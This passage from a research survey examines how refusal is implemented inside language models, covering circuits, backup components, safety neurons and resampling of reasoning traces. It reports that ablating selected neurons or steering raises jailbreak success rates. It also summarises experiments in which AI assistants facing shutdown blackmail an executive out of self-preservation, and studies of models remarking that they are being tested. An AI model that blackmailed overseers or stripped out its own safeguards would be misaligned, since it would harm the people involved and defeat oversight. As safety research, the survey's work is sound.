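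Researchers also disagree about how many independent directions refusal has. Arditi and colleagues could remove refusal using one direction, but *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites later work that found several. It notes that successfully steering refusal along one direction does not show that this direction alone controls it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether different lists of components reflect different mechanisms. The researchers studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, and should predict D. They searched for circuits (sets of components and the connections between them) using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three searches per condition in each of five models produced 75 circuits.

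Circuits from different bands contained different connections, but those found on rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. To check that the procedure could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues applied it to small models they had trained, which used separate components for two rules, and it detected the difference.

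Repeated searches would also help test whether the text source matters for refusal, because they show how much the lists of components differ when the source stays the same. If lists from the model's own refusals and from reference refusals differ no more than that, the source probably doesn't matter. However, the source may matter more for refusal than word frequency did for copying, because refusals can be worded in many ways and the copying task has only one correct next word.

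### Backups and counterweights

Redundancy also makes it easy to miss components, so Li and colleagues searched in three rounds. After each round, they held the neurons found so far at their average values on harmless prompts, labelled the altered model's new behaviour and searched again. This is close to the DAgger-style loop for attribution, except that they still tested each neuron using the probability of a refusal opening.

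In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the final list. Li and colleagues interpret the later neurons as backups that are inactive until the main ones are silenced. Some may be, but each round tests only the highest-ranked candidates, so setting aside the neurons already found also lets later rounds test neurons that the first round never tested. A control search that excluded the first 76 neurons without silencing them would show how many of the later ones are backups.

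A backup can even score higher than the component it replaces. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the right name. Patched on their own, the main heads for this task scored 0.14 and their backups scored 0.74. When the researchers held various later components at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses the same effect to search for weak components that become important when a main circuit is removed.

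Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another account of what look like backups. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. They weakened this signal in steps and measured how much each later component contributed. Within the normal range of the signal, the contribution followed a straight line:

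contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to the signal. For example, if own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. The component was already responding to the signal in the intact model, though the change makes it look like a backup that has switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

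The distinction affects how to search for refusal components. Researchers can find a backup that is inactive in the intact model only after turning off the main components. A counterweight like the one in the example already has a negative signed score in the intact model, so finding it doesn't require repeated rounds. Weakening the main components in steps would distinguish the two, because a backup's contribution should stay flat until some threshold, while a counterweight's should change steadily. Nobody seems to have tried this on refusal. The attention block that opposes refusal in Sarvam-30B would be a good place to start.

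Training can change how redundant refusal is. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to make safety less dependent on any one mechanism. In four models, the method made safety behaviour much more robust to the removal of "safety neurons" selected with the set-difference procedure of Wei and colleagues. The paper attributes this to greater redundancy. But removing the neurons also reduced accuracy on harmless tasks more than it did in the original models. The procedure may therefore have selected neurons less specific to safety after the training, in which case some of the apparent robustness comes from removing the wrong neurons.

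When a behaviour has backups, the components that can support it may also differ from those whose removal stops it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, which learns by disrupting sets of components, with Matryoshka attribution, which learns by preserving a set and disrupting the rest. Across 15 combinations of model and task, none involving refusal, Matryoshka attribution was better at preserving the behaviour in eight, while their method was better at stopping it in 12. Among the studies of refusal, Kompella and Mahajan tried to increase refusal, as did Eswar and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested what happens when refusal components are removed. These two kinds of study could therefore produce different lists of components even if every score were correct.

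## Resampling experiments and attribution in reasoning traces

A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning between a request and its refusal. If it starts again from the same request, it will usually reason differently and may reach a different decision. A researcher who scores components on one saved trace (the written reasoning from a single run) is therefore using one sample from a very large number of possible traces.

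*Beyond a Single Direction* shows that the reasoning trace can strongly affect refusal. Steering reversed 39% of refusals with the saved reasoning, 70% without it, and 94% when the steered model wrote its own reasoning. Only the last condition is on-policy for the steered model, so a test on the saved reasoning alone would have missed more than half of the effect.

When the unsteered model was then given the new reasoning, it complied with 48% of the requests. Part of the effect therefore passes through the text and remains after the steering stops. The same kind of test could show whether this is also true of Sarvam-30B. The evidence is limited to 100 requests and one model, with a single trace per request in each condition. The paper also reports that, on 50 hand-labelled replies, matching stock phrases detected only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84%.

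### Where in a trace to measure

A long trace also gives researchers many more positions at which to measure a refusal signal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained its probe on the last token of refusals and ordinary answers, then applied it throughout a model's reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the refusal score stayed high for most of the reasoning and dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Ablating a small set of attention heads cut these models' attack success rate to below 10%, so the effect appeared in their replies as well as in the probe scores.

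Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, used a similar measure on Qwen3-4B. It separated refused requests from answered ones when reasoning was off, but the two groups overlapped across the reasoning tokens when reasoning was on. The overlap may be partly due to averaging over all of those tokens, which would blur a difference that appears only near the end. But both results suggest that a high score in the middle of a trace is poor evidence that the model will refuse. Components scored at that point may contribute more to detecting harm than to refusing the request.

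### Scoring sentences by resampling

Resampling measures how much one part of a trace affects the outcome. The method comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, who studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems. Their traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. To score a sentence, they:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, and have the model finish it 100 times.
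2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and have the model finish it another 100 times.
3. From the second set, keep only the runs in which the replacement sentence has a different meaning, judged by a model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets using the KL divergence.

Bogdan and colleagues call the result counterfactual importance. It was highest for sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. An older method, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. They point out that forcing an answer undervalues early sentences, because a plan may lead reliably to the right calculation, but the model has not done that calculation yet when the researcher cuts it off.

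They also tested a method based on teacher forcing, which blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how the predictions change at every later token of the same saved trace. The two methods only weakly agreed on how strongly each sentence affects each later one, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that the blocking method leaves out. Those indirect effects are important for attribution because a component that changes an early sentence can change everything the model writes afterwards, which a fixed trace prevents.

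*Thought Anchors* also uses attention patterns on the model's own traces to identify "receiver" heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy on mathematics more than ablating random heads did. The heads were fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between scores from two halves of the problem set.

The main obstacle is the number of tokens the model must generate. Resampling every sentence of an average trace 100 times takes about 30 million tokens. Testing components this way would take even more, because the altered model has to write the whole trace again. With 300 rollouts for each of 1,000 attention heads, traces of this length would require about 1.3 billion tokens. Refusals probably need shorter traces than difficult mathematics, but the amount of generation required helps explain why researchers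 score components on saved text and generate new text only to test the final list.

### Resilience

If a researcher deletes a sentence, the model may express the same idea a little later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They resample from the point of the deletion and look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

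They applied the method to a scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI assistant, and the assistant's inbox shows that the executive responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds.

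Macar and colleagues then recalculated importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returned. All sentence types had looked about equally important under the original measure, but planning sentences stood out under the new one, while self-preservation sentences scored only 0.001 to 0.003. A divergence of 0.002 is a shift of about three percentage points for two equally likely outcomes.

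Resilience resembles redundancy among components, except that the backup is in the text. If resampling removes the sentence "this book is still in copyright", the model may write it again two sentences later and refuse anyway. A model could also recover the sentence this way after an ablation, which would hide the ablation's effect. A saved trace would hide that effect too, because it supplies the sentence whether or not the altered model would still have written it.

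A trace can also carry the influence of something it never mentions. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and moved the opening of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often when the opening was longer. Some of this increase is due to selecting traces that ended in that answer. Still, reasoning saved from an intact model could push an ablated model towards refusal in the same way, even if no sentence in it mentions refusing.

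### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

*Thought Branches* also compares text sources directly. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning so far. By this definition, a sentence the model wrote becomes off-policy when a researcher moves it into a different trace.

The researchers tried to deter blackmail, and whistleblowing in a related scenario, with sentences that did things such as express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' traces and from other traces by the same model. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those close to the intended meaning.

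The off-policy sentences had mostly close to zero effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. Sentences from the same model's other traces were no more effective than handwritten ones, so whether a sentence fits its context seems to matter, not only which model wrote it.

The gap is smaller in the text immediately after the edit. Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before each inserted sentence with the 128 after it and classified the model's reaction.

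| Source of the sentence | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 67.4% | 87.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Same model, other traces | 62.0% | 77.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 27.6% | 17.8% |
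| Other models | 64.2% | 70.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 25.7% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan only three to five percentage points more often than the others. Handwritten sentences usually changed what the model wrote next but had little effect on its final action, possibly because the model returned to its original plan later in the trace. A plan shift also doesn't always lead away from blackmail. In one example, a handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" shifted the model's focus from the executive's passcode to the affair.

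### Could the selection explain the difference?

A transformer's predictions depend only on the tokens it has received, so if a researcher wrote the same sentence the model would have sampled, the model would continue in the same way. The advantage of resampled text must therefore come from which sentences the procedure selects and where it can find them.

Some of that advantage is probably genuine. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" refers to the plan the model has just described, whereas "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. But filtering by meaning may also favour positions where the model is already close to changing its decision, because the filter can find an ethical objection only where the model sometimes raises one. If positions without a suitable candidate were dropped from the comparison, the resampled group would contain more traces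 that were easy to change. Macar and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The two kinds of edit may also differ in whether they keep the original sentence. The paper describes inserting the off-policy sentences but sampling "replacements" for the on-policy condition. If so, some of the effect could come from removing the original sentence. The main experiment's edits were at the five most important positions in each trace, where removing a sentence would matter most.

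Other results in the paper partly address these concerns. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions, so removing important sentences probably does not explain all of it. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect even when resampled, so resampling does not enlarge every effect. The researchers also had an AI agent write sentences using the model's token probabilities, and these still worked less well than resampled ones. High probability alone is therefore not enough to match resampling, and selection remains a possible explanation. A stricter test would use only positions where resampling succeeds and compare each resampled sentence with a handwritten one of the same meaning.

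The pattern also changed on mathematics problems, where resampled sentences had no local effect 32.3% of the time, more often than any other kind of sentence. For handwritten sentences, the figure was 9.2%. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

These experiments identify causes in the text rather than in the model's components. They cover a few blackmail and whistleblowing prompts, and refusal may respond differently. Their results suggest that it is risky to edit a saved trace by hand and treat the result as typical of the model. If a component seems to have no effect after a handwritten change of mind, the added sentence may not have affected the model's output at all.

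### Attribution on sampled completions at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, score components on text sampled from the model under study. Their components are the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many directions, with only a few active at a time. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions from prompts that produced both kinds.

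For each completion, a latent's score at one token of the prompt is approximately

score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the completion. A latent scores high if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the completion more likely. The researchers average the score over the prompt and subtract the aligned completion's score from the misaligned one's.

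This difference is close to the derivative of the log-odds in the section on mathematics, which equals the mean score over replies with a behaviour minus the mean score over replies without it. The difference keeps the signs of the scores. Both completions come from the same model and prompt, so authorship cannot create a difference between them, as it can when Wei and colleagues subtract GPT answers from Llama refusals. But with only 35 pairs, accidental differences in wording may not average out.

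To test causality, Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with each of the 100 highest-scoring latents, sampled new completions and had GPT-5 grade them. More of these latents changed the rate of misalignment than did the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. Ranking latents by that difference resembles the change score used by Chen and colleagues. A second case study, which used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, gave the same result.

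One latent, which represents provocative, over-the-top language, ranked first in both studies and was the strongest for producing either behaviour. A component can therefore pass a causal test on new text and still relate more to tone than to the specific behaviour, and the same could happen with refusal.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing write that attribution seems best computed on completions the model itself sampled, because the method estimates which latents caused the text. They base this on reasoning and did not repeat the analysis on prefilled text or another model's completions. Their method would suit refusal on prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Such prompts were fairly common in Larsen's test.

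### Neurons found on models' own replies and reasoning

Yan and colleagues also looked for safety neurons using text the models generated. They had each model answer a set of harmful requests, joined each reply to its request, and recorded the activations. They then repeated this after adding a sentence to each request that stated a criminal purpose, which made refusal more likely. They selected the neurons whose peak activation rose most with the added sentence, and kept those that appeared in every pair.

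Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful replies by an average of 13.3 points, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. Accuracy on mathematics fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons, so the selected neurons were not specific to safety.

The contrast may not have isolated refusal, even though the models wrote the replies themselves. In Qwen3-4B, the added sentence lowered the rate of harmful replies from 22.9% to 5%. So at least 72% of the requests got no harmful reply in either version, but a neuron still had to stand out in those pairs. The recorded text also included the request, so a neuron that responds to statements about crime could meet both conditions without contributing to refusal.

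Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, searched for "safety think neurons", which they believe carry safety information from a model's reasoning into its reply. They sampled replies from Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B to 700 harmful queries and their translations, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the model's internal state at the reply tokens, and kept those that ranked high only with reasoning on. Each model wrote both sets of text, so the sets don't differ in authorship. But the method compares reasoning on with reasoning off, and the researchers kept both safe and unsafe replies, so the score doesn't measure refusal specifically.

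The evidence linking the selected neurons to safety comes from masking them. On the MultiJail benchmark, this raised the attack success rate from 15.5% to 31.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 7.9% to 51.8% for Gemma4-12B. Masking the same number of random neurons in the same layers gave rates of 15.9% and 9.4%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the selected neurons to make the models safer, and trained random neurons as a control. Both reduced the attack success rate on MultiJail to below 2%. But Qwen3-8B refused 52.0% of safe requests after the random neurons were trained, compared with 6.4% after the selected neurons were trained and 4.4% before either. Judged by attack success rate alone, the two lists of neurons would have looked almost equally good, as in the control experiment by Kasliwal and colleagues.

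Zhang and colleagues took requests in six languages other than English and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had produced for the English versions. The average attack success rate hardly changed, moving from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma4-12B. This seems to conflict with *Beyond a Single Direction*, which replaced reasoning that led to refusal with reasoning written under steering towards compliance. The English reasoning probably had little effect because it was similar to the reasoning it replaced. The models often reason in English whatever the language of the prompt. Individual replies may also have changed in opposite directions, leaving the average almost the same.

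Reasoning models sometimes write that a request looks like a test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) compared neuron activity during 147 such sentences, in traces sampled from QwQ-32B, with activity during the rest of each trace. The text on both sides of the comparison therefore had the same author, request and format. Only three of the 147 sentences contained explicit refusal wording.

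Holding the selected neurons at their average values from the other sentences while the model wrote nearly eliminated the remarks and also reduced refusal. On questions where the model made no such remark with or without the intervention, the refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, while the same intervention on matched random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. Neurons selected for one behaviour can thus affect refusal even when the text used to select them contains hardly any refusals.

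Feng and colleagues then estimated how the intervention reduced refusals. When they repeated it but preserved each layer's output along the refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals returned. They attribute at most 4% to 10% of the decrease to the missing remarks about being tested, with a margin of error that includes zero, and the rest to other internal changes. However, this estimate covers only those remarks, and the model wrote new reasoning in every condition that could differ in many other ways. Giving the new reasoning to the unaltered model, as *Beyond a Single Direction* did, would show how much of the decrease comes from the reasoning text as a whole.
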